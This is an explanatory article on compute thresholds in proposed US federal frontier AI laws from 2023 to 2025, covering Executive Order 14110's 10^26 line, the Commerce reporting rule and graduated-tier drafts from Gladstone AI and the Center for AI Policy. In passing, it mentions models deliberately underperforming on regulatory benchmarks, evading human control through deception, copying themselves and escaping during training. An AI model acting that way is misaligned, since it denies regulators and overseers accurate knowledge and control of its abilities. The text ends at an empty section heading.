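# Compute tiers in proposed US federal frontier AI legislation, 2023 to 2025

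## Training compute, thresholds and the path of a federal bill

Between 2023 and 2025, members of the United States Congress and several advocacy groups proposed federal laws for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, often called frontier models. Depending on the proposal, developers would have had to report to the government, test their models or obtain a licence. To decide which models these duties covered, the drafters mostly relied on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold was 10^26 operations, a figure that President Biden's executive order on AI had introduced in October 2023. None of the proposals became law.

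### Counting operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. During training, the developer's computers feed text through the model in small pieces called tokens, measure how badly the model predicted each next token, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error. The computers do all of this by multiplying and adding. Each multiplication or addition is one operation, or FLOP (floating-point operation), named after the number format that most AI training uses.

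For an ordinary language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of the total:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to process one token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

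The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for developers under the EU's AI Act, but only for "dense" models, in which every parameter is used for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only part of the network. For those, researchers count only the parameters active for a given token, as *UberWeb* (2026) does in its table of open models. Even a very large mixture-of-experts model can therefore have a modest compute total.

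Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient worked case because Meta published the inputs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

Meta reports the same total, a little under 4 × 10^25. A law with a threshold of 10^26 would not have covered this model, but the EU's threshold of 10^25 does. Meta would have crossed 10^26 by training the same model on about 41 trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23, less than a hundredth of the American figure of 10^26.

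These totals are easy to confuse with speeds, partly because "FLOPs" can mean either several operations or operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that rate. A single A100 would need roughly 10,000 years to reach 10^26 operations.

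Meta used up to 16,384 newer chips, each sustaining about 400 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take about 67 days. Half as many chips running for twice as long would perform the same number of operations, and the legal result under a compute threshold would be the same. The executive order also set a separate threshold for computing clusters, measured in operations per second, but it concerned ownership of the hardware rather than any particular model.

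The second standard way to estimate training compute works even for models that the formula does not fit. The developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they achieved (about 41 per cent in Meta's largest configuration).

Neither method settles which computation to count, and there is no agreed standard. The main dispute is over work done after pre-training, the first and largest training run. This includes fine-tuning, in which developers refine the model on smaller sets of examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent and developers repeat it many times. The EU uses a cumulative count that includes fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data. The Commission excludes safety testing and failed experiments, and it accepts estimates within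 a 30 per cent margin.

Heim and Koessler think the exact method of estimating training compute is not critical while the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for the general picture, but the method matters for a developer with an estimate of 8 × 10^25 operations. A 30 per cent error would put that developer's model over a 10^26 threshold, and a statute has to give the developer a definite answer.

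### Why drafters chose compute

Much of the appeal of a compute threshold is that developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, from the planned number of parameters and tokens. With so much money at stake, they will already have done this calculation. A law can therefore impose duties on the training itself, such as protecting the model against theft, and developers can know in advance that those duties apply. Capability tests can't provide this advance notice because they require a model that has already been built.

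Compute is also easier to measure than the alternatives. It is a single number that does not depend on the tester's judgement, and outsiders can check it without seeing the model or its data. Cloud companies already bill customers by chip-hours, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that an inspector could convert those bills into operations. Capability tests have no comparable standard, and their results can shift with small changes in how the tester words a question. A developer could also train a model to do badly on purpose on the tests that trigger regulation. Developers have less reason to avoid regulation by using less compute because, with methods held fixed, that makes the model worse.

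A high threshold spares universities and start-ups without a separate exemption, at least until chips become much cheaper, because they do not spend enough on one model to reach it. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for one of 10^26 about $70 million. The true cost of such a project is higher, because they assume a rental price for chips that they call "rather optimistic" and leave out staff and all the computing before the final run. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, and by the journal article's estimate it used only about a fifth of 10^26 operations.

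Compute thresholds make sense only if compute is connected with danger. That connection rests on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make fewer prediction errors as developers increase parameters, data and compute together. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, through misuse or because more people rely on them.

### A proxy for risk

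Compute predicts error rates fairly well, error rates predict capabilities less well, and the harm a capability causes depends on who has it and what defences exist. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

Some dangerous models will fall below any compute threshold high enough to exempt small developers. Researchers once set MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, to search for the most toxic compounds instead of the least toxic. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. Specialised scientific models like this can need very little training compute. General models can also become more capable after pre-training. Fine-tuning, better prompting and access to tools can each add as much capability as a fivefold increase in training compute, and sometimes more than a twentyfold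 increase would.

Inference, the computation a model uses when it answers, poses a newer problem for these thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a developer could match the results of a model above the threshold by letting a model below it compute for much longer on each problem. Adding inference to the legal total would not be a simple fix, because the total would then depend on how each customer used the model.

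Other models will exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations and do no particular harm. Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in the outcome, made this case for the industry in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024). In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, conclude that compute rules will always cover some models they should not and miss some they should. They also worry that developers will stop training just short of the threshold. A developer planning 1.1 × 10^26 operations gives up little by stopping at 9.9 × 10^25, but one planning ten times as much would defeat the project's purpose by stopping there.

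Defenders of thresholds accept most of this. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, compare a compute threshold to a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, which nobody can prove superior to 66. On inference, they reply that when two models get the same computing time to answer, the one with more training compute still tends to do better. That is a fair answer to the claim that training compute no longer matters, but it does not address the weaker model that someone runs for longer. They also expect any fixed number to go out of date, partly because training methods keep getting more efficient, so they consider an update clause, which says who may change a threshold and how, a central part of the law. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, go further and want lawmakers to be able to replace the measure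 itself.

How much the crudeness matters depends on what happens to a developer whose model crosses the line.

### What a threshold triggers

A covered model is one that meets a law's definition, and the lightest duty a law can attach to it is reporting. Under the executive order, companies had to tell the government about training runs above the compute threshold, describe how they protected the finished model, and submit the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The order did not prohibit training or releasing a model.

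An evaluation duty requires the developer or an outside tester to find out whether the model can do specified dangerous things, such as help a novice make a weapon. Licensing is the strictest requirement, because the developer needs the government's permission before training or release. Some proposals would have nearly the same effect through pre-deployment review, in which the government checks the model and may prohibit its deployment.

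Heim and Koessler propose that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. By that rule, compute alone can justify requiring a report or an evaluation, but it is poor grounds for refusing a licence. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* likewise argues that compute should select the models to examine and that the examination should govern release. A licensing law can also satisfy the rule if compute only determines who must apply. Drafters can also supplement or replace the compute threshold with a capability condition, which is a requirement about what the model can do or what its developer designed it to do.

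The proposals arranged their thresholds in three ways. The simplest was one threshold with the same duties for every covered model. This is easy to read and enforce, though a small increase in compute can take a developer from having no duties to having all of them.

Graduated compute tiers soften that step by setting two or more thresholds, with heavier duties at each. Under the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, an advocacy group's draft, developers of lower-compute models would have had to register them and run benchmark tests, while developers of higher-compute models would have had to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit. With tiers, drafters have to defend and update several numbers, when even one was already hard to defend. Federal law already uses compute tiers in another area. Since January 2025, a Treasury Department rule on American investment in Chinese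 AI has required notice of certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^23 operations and has banned certain deals above 10^25.

The remaining arrangement uses a single compute threshold followed by licensing tiers. A model above the threshold goes to a regulator, which assesses its risk and decides on that basis how widely the developer may release it. Because the licensing tiers depend on assessed risk, two models with identical compute totals could receive different licences. Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King used a single threshold in their 2024 framework, which would have triggered notice to the government, evaluation and licensing before deployment. All the texts written in Congress used a single compute threshold, and graduated compute tiers appeared mainly in advocacy groups' drafts.

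### How a bill advances or expires

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill. The chamber numbers it and refers it to the committee that handles its subject, or sometimes to several. Most bills get no further. The committee's chair largely controls which bills receive a hearing, where witnesses testify, and which go to markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber.

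After markup, the bill needs time on the floor and a majority vote. In the Senate it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The other chamber must then pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Sponsors sometimes skip some of these steps by attaching their text to a larger bill that Congress is almost certain to pass, such as the annual defence authorisation.

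Each Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end of it expires. The 118th Congress ran from January 2023 to January 2025, and the 119th runs to January 2027. To try again, a sponsor must reintroduce the bill under a new number and start over in committee. A bill introduced in the last weeks of a Congress has almost no chance of a markup. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, but a later president can revoke it, as President Trump did with Biden's AI order on taking office in January 2025.

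Several of the best-known proposals on frontier AI were frameworks, discussion drafts or model legislation rather than bills. A framework describes what its authors think a law should do, often in only a few pages of ordinary prose. It has no bill number or committee assignment, and it can leave out details that a statute would have to specify, such as how to count operations. A discussion draft is closer to a bill because it contains legal text, but its sponsors circulate it for comment before introducing a bill, and they may never introduce one. Model legislation is also full legal text, written by an outside group for legislators to adopt in whole or in part, but Congress cannot act on it until a member introduces it.

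## The 2023 licensing proposals and the executive order's 10^26 line

Senators discussed licensing AI models months before the federal government set a compute threshold. On 16 May 2023, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard three witnesses on how to regulate AI. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the hearing, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. In his opening statement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models "above a threshold of capabilities" (Hendrix, 2023).

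### Capability, use or reach

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, liked the idea. He pointed out that nuclear power plants need a licence from a federal commission, and asked whether AI tools should need one too and whether an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" should oversee them. Altman said yes to both and agreed that such an agency should be able to revoke licences. At the same hearing, he described the agency's job as licensing "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" (quoted in Wheeler 2023).

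Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, with the strictest rules for those that put people at most risk. She saw no need for a new agency and conceded only that some tools might "potentially" need a licence. Senator Chris Coons of Delaware objected that the existing regulators she would rely on lacked resources and legal powers.

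Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, proposed a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's, and an agency that could recall products afterwards. He told the senators that if a company plans to release something to 100 million people, someone must review it first.

The witnesses had offered three tests for which models to regulate: what a model can do, what people use it for and how many people it reaches. All three appeared in federal proposals before the end of the year. Altman's test, capability, was hard to use for licensing development because it needs a finished model. OpenAI's leaders allowed for a substitute when they proposed an international authority for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The authority would oversee any effort above a "capability (or resources like compute)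 threshold", according to *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*, in the International Business Times.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced a framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023, as Inside Privacy reported in *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework is about a page long, and its first item is a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, has the full text of the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

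Companies would have had to register with the oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. To get a licence, they would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could have audited applicants, and the senators suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the law alongside it. They also wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, to reduce the risk that it would come to serve the companies it regulated. This concern was reasonable because OpenAI, the best-known company that would have needed a licence, had itself asked for licensing.

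The framework thus combined Altman's test with Montgomery's, but it left both undefined. It included no compute figure, parameter count, benchmark score or other measure of what makes a model "sophisticated". The only guide was the example of GPT-4. A company whose model was slightly weaker than GPT-4, or much smaller but just as good at some tasks, could not have told whether it needed a licence. The framework also left open whether a company needed the licence before training or only before release. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, also noted that appropriate licensing would require defining its key elements.

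The remaining four items went well beyond frontier models. The senators wanted victims of AI harms to be able to sue, and wanted Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. They also called for export controls on advanced models and hardware, disclosure of information about training data, and a right to human review when a company uses AI to make decisions about people. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. The two senators introduced their bill on advanced AI, which centred on testing, in 2025.

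### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Its compute thresholds are in section 4.2. Most of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, cover other matters, including privacy, jobs and the government's own use of AI.

Biden ordered the Secretary of Commerce to require, within 90 days, reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these mainly by their capabilities. A model had to perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evading human control through deception. It also had to be general-purpose, trained on broad data, and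 have at least tens of billions of parameters. A model that met these conditions was covered even if the company released it with safeguards.

The Secretary had to set technical conditions that would decide who reported, and until then three interim thresholds applied:

- for any model, more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations in training;
- for a model trained primarily on biological sequence data, more than 10^23 operations;
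- for a computing cluster in a single data centre, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with connections between machines faster than 100 gigabits per second.

The general threshold matched the definition only roughly, but that is tolerable for a reporting duty, since one purpose of the reports was to find out which large models are dangerous.

The threshold for models trained on biological sequence data (strings such as the letters of DNA or the amino acids in a protein) is a thousandth of the general one. That is quite low by the standards of language models, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama mentioned earlier took about seven times as much compute. The lower threshold partly addresses the objection that specialised models can be dangerous with little compute, but only for biology. It would not have covered a tool like MegaSyn, which does not work mainly with sequences.

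The cluster threshold equals about 100,000 of the chips Meta used to train Llama 3.1, about six times as many as Meta had in use. A cluster exactly at the threshold would take 11.6 days to perform 10^26 operations at full theoretical speed, or about four weeks at the efficiency Meta achieved. Owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, so the government would have known who had the hardware to train a covered model in about a month.

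Developers above the model threshold had to report on three subjects, and to keep doing so as their work went on:

- their current and planned training, including how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model weights (the trained parameters, which are enough to run the model), and how they protected those weights against theft;
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to improve those results and make the model safer.

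The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report any tests they had run on whether the model could copy itself, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events through software, or help people outside governments obtain biological weapons.

Biden also applied the 10^26 threshold to foreign customers of American cloud companies. Commerce was to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their computers to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking. Under the interim test, the model had to meet both general thresholds by requiring more than 10^26 operations and being trained on a cluster of the specified size. This provision relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign transactions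 during a declared emergency.

### Defence law and the reporting rule

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require the reports from American developers. The Act, a Korean War law that helps the president keep American industry ready to supply the armed forces, allows the president to obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of industry's capacity to support national defence. Earlier orders had delegated that power to the Department of Commerce, which gave it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, better known for export controls.

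On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the Bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified. On 11 September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The statute it relied on required it to justify the reports on defence grounds. It argued that makers of military aircraft, satellites and security software already used AI and would need dual-use foundation models to keep up with foreign competitors. The government therefore needed to know, the Bureau said, whether American companies were building such models and whether the models were reliable and secure. The Bureau added that the government also had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

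This plausibly justifies collecting information, but it would have been a poor basis for a licence, because the provision is about obtaining information and the Bureau did not claim the power to stop a company from training or releasing a model.

Under the proposed rule, a company would have emailed the Bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October. The Bureau would have replied with questions on the subjects listed in the executive order, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. After reporting, a company would have had to confirm each quarter that it had nothing new to report, until it had done so seven times in a row. All the answers would have been confidential.

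The rule also settled some questions about counting operations that the order had left open. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, which agrees with the factor of 6 in the standard formula. "Training" includes fine-tuning as well as pre-training. It remains unclear whether operations from separate stages are added together, because the threshold applies to "any AI model training run". Suppose a developer used 8 × 10^25 operations in pre-training and 3 × 10^25 in fine-tuning. The developer would have to report only if the two stages count as a single run, because neither reaches the threshold alone.

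For clusters, the Bureau proposed raising the connection speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropping the requirement that all the machines be in a single data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

The survey would have been a small burden. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model or cluster thresholds, and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on it. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one person's time.

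The public comment period closed on 11 October 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and AGORA now lists the order as defunct. The revocation ended the instruction to require the reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could order similar reports without asking Congress.

### Why 10^26?

The government does not appear to have publicly explained why it chose 10^26. The order sets the threshold without giving a reason, and the proposed rule repeats it and asks for comments but gives no reason either. The same is true of the 10^23 threshold for biological models.

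The best clue is where the line fell. By the Bureau's assessment in September 2024, 10^26 was above "all or virtually all models in use", and GPT-4 had used about a fifth of it by the estimate given earlier. Whatever the drafters' reasoning, the effect was to leave existing models alone and cover the next generation. *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, from ABC News, reports that people who wrote such rules described them as an imperfect starting point for making that separation. (The article mistakenly gives the figure as operations per second.)

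Scott Wiener, a California state senator whose AI safety bill also used 10^26, wrote that developers had already tested the existing public models for highly hazardous capabilities, so a threshold above them exempts models that the evidence shows cannot cause critical harm. This is a good reason to set the threshold somewhere above the models of the day, but not a reason to choose 10^26 in particular. 5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^26 might have worked as well, and a round power of ten may have been convenient. The argument also weakens as training methods improve, and Yacine Jernite, who leads policy research at the AI company Hugging Face, thought in 2024 that the measure was already starting to become obsolete.

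The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 operations was the size of model needed to "cure cancer". This objection has little force against Biden's order, which would have required the model's developer only to report to the government and answer its questions, but it would be more serious against a licence requirement. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that supports AI safety laws, accepted that the thresholds did not capture exactly what their supporters wanted, but he thought that was a poor argument for doing nothing.

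The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to regularly update the technical conditions, including the 10^26 threshold, after consulting the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. It gave Congress no role in these updates. In its one attempt at a permanent rule, Commerce kept the threshold at 10^26.

### A transparency bill that counted users

Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California, both Democrats, introduced a bill on 22 December 2023 that based its threshold on usage instead. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (2023), or H.R. 6881, would have covered companies that provided a model producing more than 100,000 outputs a month or with more than 30,000 monthly users. An output could be text, an image, video or audio. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could have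 changed both numbers by regulation.

The sponsors were mainly concerned with copyright and consumer protection. Their findings cite lawsuits against AI companies, including one that Getty Images brought against Stability AI over an image generator, and mention the inaccurate and biased information that models give the public. The FTC would have had nine months to write standards on what companies must disclose to it and to the public. It would have had to consider including the sources of the training data, how companies collected and labelled the data, the model's known limitations, and its performance on questions about medicine, elections, policing and similar subjects. Blumenthal had raised a similar idea at the May hearing, when he asked about "nutrition labels" for AI models. The bill lists training compute only as another item for possible disclosure, and it does not require companies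 to obtain a licence or test their models.

Counting users makes sense for these aims because a model that misinforms people does more damage when more people rely on it. It would make less sense for the dangers in Biden's order, because a company does not know how many users a model will have before releasing it, and a developer that kept a powerful model for its own staff might never reach the threshold.

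The thresholds were also low. A thousand people making four requests a day would produce 120,000 outputs a month, enough to cross the line. MeriTalk's *House Bill Looks to Make AI Models More Transparent* reports that the sponsors said they wanted to protect small companies that deploy AI. The definition works against that aim because it counts all the outputs of the underlying model, including those that other companies' customers generate. Read literally, it would cover a start-up with a dozen customers selling a service built on GPT-4. The FTC would have had to consider alternative rules for models adapted from other models, which might have helped some of these companies.

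The definition of a foundation model was also an awkward fit. The sponsors took it almost word for word from the executive order, lowering the minimum size from tens of billions of parameters to one billion but keeping the condition that the model could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. An image generator at the centre of a copyright dispute might not meet that condition.

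The bill had five sponsors, all Democrats (LegiScan, 2023). The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and it expired there when the 118th Congress ended. Beyer's second attempt, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), raised the user threshold to 10 million and added 10^26 operations as an alternative trigger.

### What carried into 2024

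By the end of 2023, the executive branch had set a threshold of 10^26 and two senators had proposed a licensing plan, but nobody in Congress had combined the two. Biden had tied the threshold to a confidential report. No reason for the number had been published, which would be much harder to excuse in a licensing law. Four senators nonetheless used the number in a licensing proposal in April 2024, and AGORA's copy of their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) cites Executive Order 14110 as the source of the number.

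## Advocacy groups' draft laws with graduated tiers, 2024 to 2025

Before the four senators released their framework, several outside groups published plans with graduated compute tiers, some ending in a ban on the largest models. The Future of Life Institute (2023) outlined one in October 2023 as a table of safety levels. One level would have required developers to register with a national authority and accept safety audits. The next, which the institute marked with 10^26 operations and "potential for major harm", would have required the authority to approve a safety plan in advance.

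In early 2024, two American groups developed the idea of compute tiers further. Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the government on AI risks, wrote a long action plan, and the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, wrote a complete bill.

### Gladstone AI's example tiers

The State Department commissioned Gladstone's work in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract, according to TIME. Over thirteen months the company consulted more than 200 people in governments, AI companies and safety organisations. The result was *Defense in Depth* (2024), by Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall. It did not become government policy, and it opens with a notice that the views are the authors' own.

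Under the plan, the executive branch would first impose temporary safeguards, a step projected to take one to three years. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration with power to write rules and to license the development and deployment of AI. The plan also called for criminal and civil liability for AI harms and, eventually, an international agency.

One proposal would decide how strict licensing should be by using the breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system as good as the best existing one. Its example target was 18 months for matching GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. The government would choose the actual target based on how much warning its emergency planners needed.

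By rough arithmetic, performing GPT-4's estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 18 months, as in the example, requires 4.4 × 10^17 operations per second, which about 1,100 of the chips in Meta's Llama cluster could sustain. To meet its target, an agency would have to stop unlicensed groups from gathering more chips than that. The limit would be lower if the agency assumed, as it should when planning for the worst case, that those groups had found a more efficient way to train.

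The plan illustrated the licensing system with four tiers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gives the figures in *On the Gladstone Report*:

- Tier 1 covered models below 10^23 operations.
- Tier 2 began at 10^23. Developers had to check how these models scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to medicine.
- Tier 3 began at 10^24, but a smaller model also entered it by scoring 70 per cent on MMLU. The authors warned that a leak of a Tier 3 model's weights could create a serious national security risk, and Mowshowitz took the tier to rule out publishing them.
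- Tier 4 began at 10^25. The authors considered these models too dangerous to develop for now, because their developers might lose control of them.

TIME reported that the plan would have required frontier companies to get government permission to train and deploy new models above the lower of two main thresholds. The plan also urged the government to consider making it a crime to publish the weights of powerful models.

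Mowshowitz liked the structure but thought the thresholds were far too low. GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and, narrowly, Inflection-2 were already in Tier 4, so a ban at 10^25 would have meant either withdrawing products already on sale or giving their owners a permanent monopoly. He expected the thresholds, taken literally, to gravely harm American competitiveness and push development abroad, mostly to friendly countries such as Britain. He would have started Tier 2 at 10^24 and Tier 3 somewhere between 10^25 and 10^26. He thought 10^27 was the lowest realistic threshold for an outright ban and 10^28 a more likely one.

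Edouard Harris replied in the comments that the numbers were "only examples for illustration". He wrote that they were meant to show how an agency could calculate consistent thresholds, and that any particular figure might be out of date within months. The plan's summary supports him, since it leaves regulators to set and update their own thresholds. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway, so the plan should have used the ones its authors would actually choose. His point seems right, especially for a ban. Harris also endorsed TIME's description of an example threshold "just above" the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini. That description is hard to reconcile with a line at 10^25, which is about half of GPT-4's estimated total.

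Another commenter defended low thresholds because training methods keep improving and regulators are unlikely ever to lower a threshold once they set it. A threshold that will still cover dangerous models in a few years may therefore have to be low enough to cover GPT-4 today. Even so, the commenter expected compute rules to work only for a few years. A low threshold also means regulating many harmless models at first in order to cover a few dangerous ones later.

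Gladstone AI later wrote a guide for Congress that recommended open hearings on licensing and liability.

### The Center for AI Policy's levels of concern

The Center for AI Policy published draft legislation for the licensing part of Gladstone's plan. Its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* page (2024), dated 11 March, describes the draft as corresponding to that part, though the group did not endorse all of the 284-page plan. The draft called its new agency the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, almost the same name as in Gladstone's plan.

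The Center for AI Policy formally announced the draft on 9 April. In its *Release* (2024), executive director Jason Green-Lowe argued that private companies "lack the right incentives" to deal fully with the risk, so federal law had to make them do it.

The president would have nominated the agency's head, subject to Senate confirmation. Senior officials could not have owned AI stocks or worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and could not have lobbied for three years after leaving. Mowshowitz wondered whether these rules were too harsh.

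Mowshowitz's *RTFB* goes through the draft section by section and quotes its definitions. The drafters sorted AI systems into levels of concern:

| Level | Definition | Initial test | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low concern (Tier 1) | No capabilities likely to pose major security risks | Less than 10^24 operations in the final training run | None |
| Medium concern (Tier 2) | A small chance of acquiring such a capability | At least 10^24 operations, unless the system meets the criteria for a higher tier | Registered training plan and monthly tests |
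| High concern (Tier 3) | At least one capability that could pose major security risks, or capabilities at or very near the frontier | Listed criteria, including a score of 80 per cent on any of several benchmarks | Separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
| Extremely high concern | Left to the agency, which had 12 months to write it | None yet | Deployment requirements due within 30 months |

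Compute alone could move a system from low to medium concern. The step from medium to high could depend on the system's capabilities, so two models with the same total compute might have had very different duties. A system could also be of high concern just for being among the best available, because the drafters considered the threats from frontier systems "not yet fully understood".

Mowshowitz thought the 10^24 threshold was too low. It was a hundredth of the threshold in Biden's order, and at the prices Heim and Koessler assume, the compute for a training run of that size costs about $700,000. The 8-billion-parameter Llama described earlier would have fallen just below it. But the drafters attached much lighter duties to their lowest threshold than Gladstone's example attached to 10^25. If cruder measures should trigger lighter duties, a low threshold for registration and testing is easier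 to justify than a ban on models the size of GPT-4.

Even so, the medium-concern tier was more burdensome than the reporting rule under Biden's order, because developers in it could have been forced to stop training.

### From registration to a permit

Suppose a company plans a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters and wants to train it on 5 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) = 2.1 × 10^24 operations

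This is just over twice the threshold, so the model is of medium concern. Before training, the company registers a plan with the agency. The plan lists the people responsible, the location of the computers (including any cloud service), the maximum compute and the model's purpose. Under the draft, the company also submits the model's final scores on the agency's benchmarks. Mowshowitz found this odd, since the company could only forecast the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet.

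The company rents 500 chips of the kind Meta used, enough to finish the run in about four months. It tests the unfinished model each month. The best benchmark score is 55 per cent after the first month, 70 after the second and 82 after the third. The third score is over the limit of 80, so the company must report it and stop training, with about 1.6 × 10^24 operations done and a quarter of the run left.

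These monthly tests partly solve the problem that capability tests need a finished model, because the agency can learn about a dangerous capability during training. But a model that exceeded the limit the day after one test could train for nearly a month before the next. The developer might also arrange for a low score. The draft made it a misdemeanour to deliberately sabotage a benchmark result to get less scrutiny, but Mowshowitz thought this should be a felony because it amounts to lying on an application.

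The company's model is now of high concern. To resume the run, the company needs a training permit for this particular system. It also needs a permit to possess the weights, presumably including the partly trained ones already on its disks. The cluster needs a hardware permit, though the cloud provider may be the one to apply, since the criteria include checks on customers and protection against physical theft.

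For the training permit, the company describes the most capable system it intends to build and explains why that would be safe. The agency also considers whether the company has a theory that predicts how the model's capabilities will develop, and how the company will respond if the predictions fail, including by halting completely. Other criteria cover the compute budget, the schedule and precautions against the model escaping during training.

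Three officials, chosen at random from a pool that the draft calls "AI Judges", review the application with help from private technical evaluators. The judges are people, and Mowshowitz suggested a different title to make this clear. They have 60 days, though the drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the capacity to meet that deadline. If the company keeps its chips idle while it waits, 60 days of rent raises the computing cost of the whole run by about half. A $1.5 million project with solid backing could afford this, but it could put a small company out of business.

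The panel can ask for revisions or impose conditions such as outside audits, tests that try to break into the company's systems, a limit on compute, or liability insurance. If the panel refuses the permit, the company can go to an appeals board, which may consider the whole case afresh, and then to the courts.

If the panel agrees and the company finishes training, it then needs a deployment permit for the final version and a specified group of users. The criteria include evidence that the model is "robustly aligned", meaning it reliably behaves as intended, and plans to monitor it and shut it down if necessary. If the company makes a substantial change to the model or the user base, it must apply again. Adding features that were not in the original training permit also requires a new one. Mowshowitz could not tell what counted as a feature, or whether software built around the model counted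 as part of it.

A developer that trained after being refused a permit would have committed a felony, punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison. Improving a frontier model without ever applying for a permit would have been only a misdemeanour, with a sentence of six months to a year. As Mowshowitz noticed, this creates a bad incentive, because a developer that expects a refusal is safer not applying.

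The draft also included a quick route, with a form of less than two pages, for specialised systems such as weather forecasters, fraud detectors, search engines and image generators. A company could not use it for a general-purpose model. Mowshowitz argued that eligibility should depend on what the underlying model can do, since an image generator might still be capable of something dangerous. Jules Robins, another reader of the draft, worried that training for a narrow task can produce broad abilities. For instance, a system that predicts supply and demand very well may need to forecast much of the rest of the world.

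### The objections to permits

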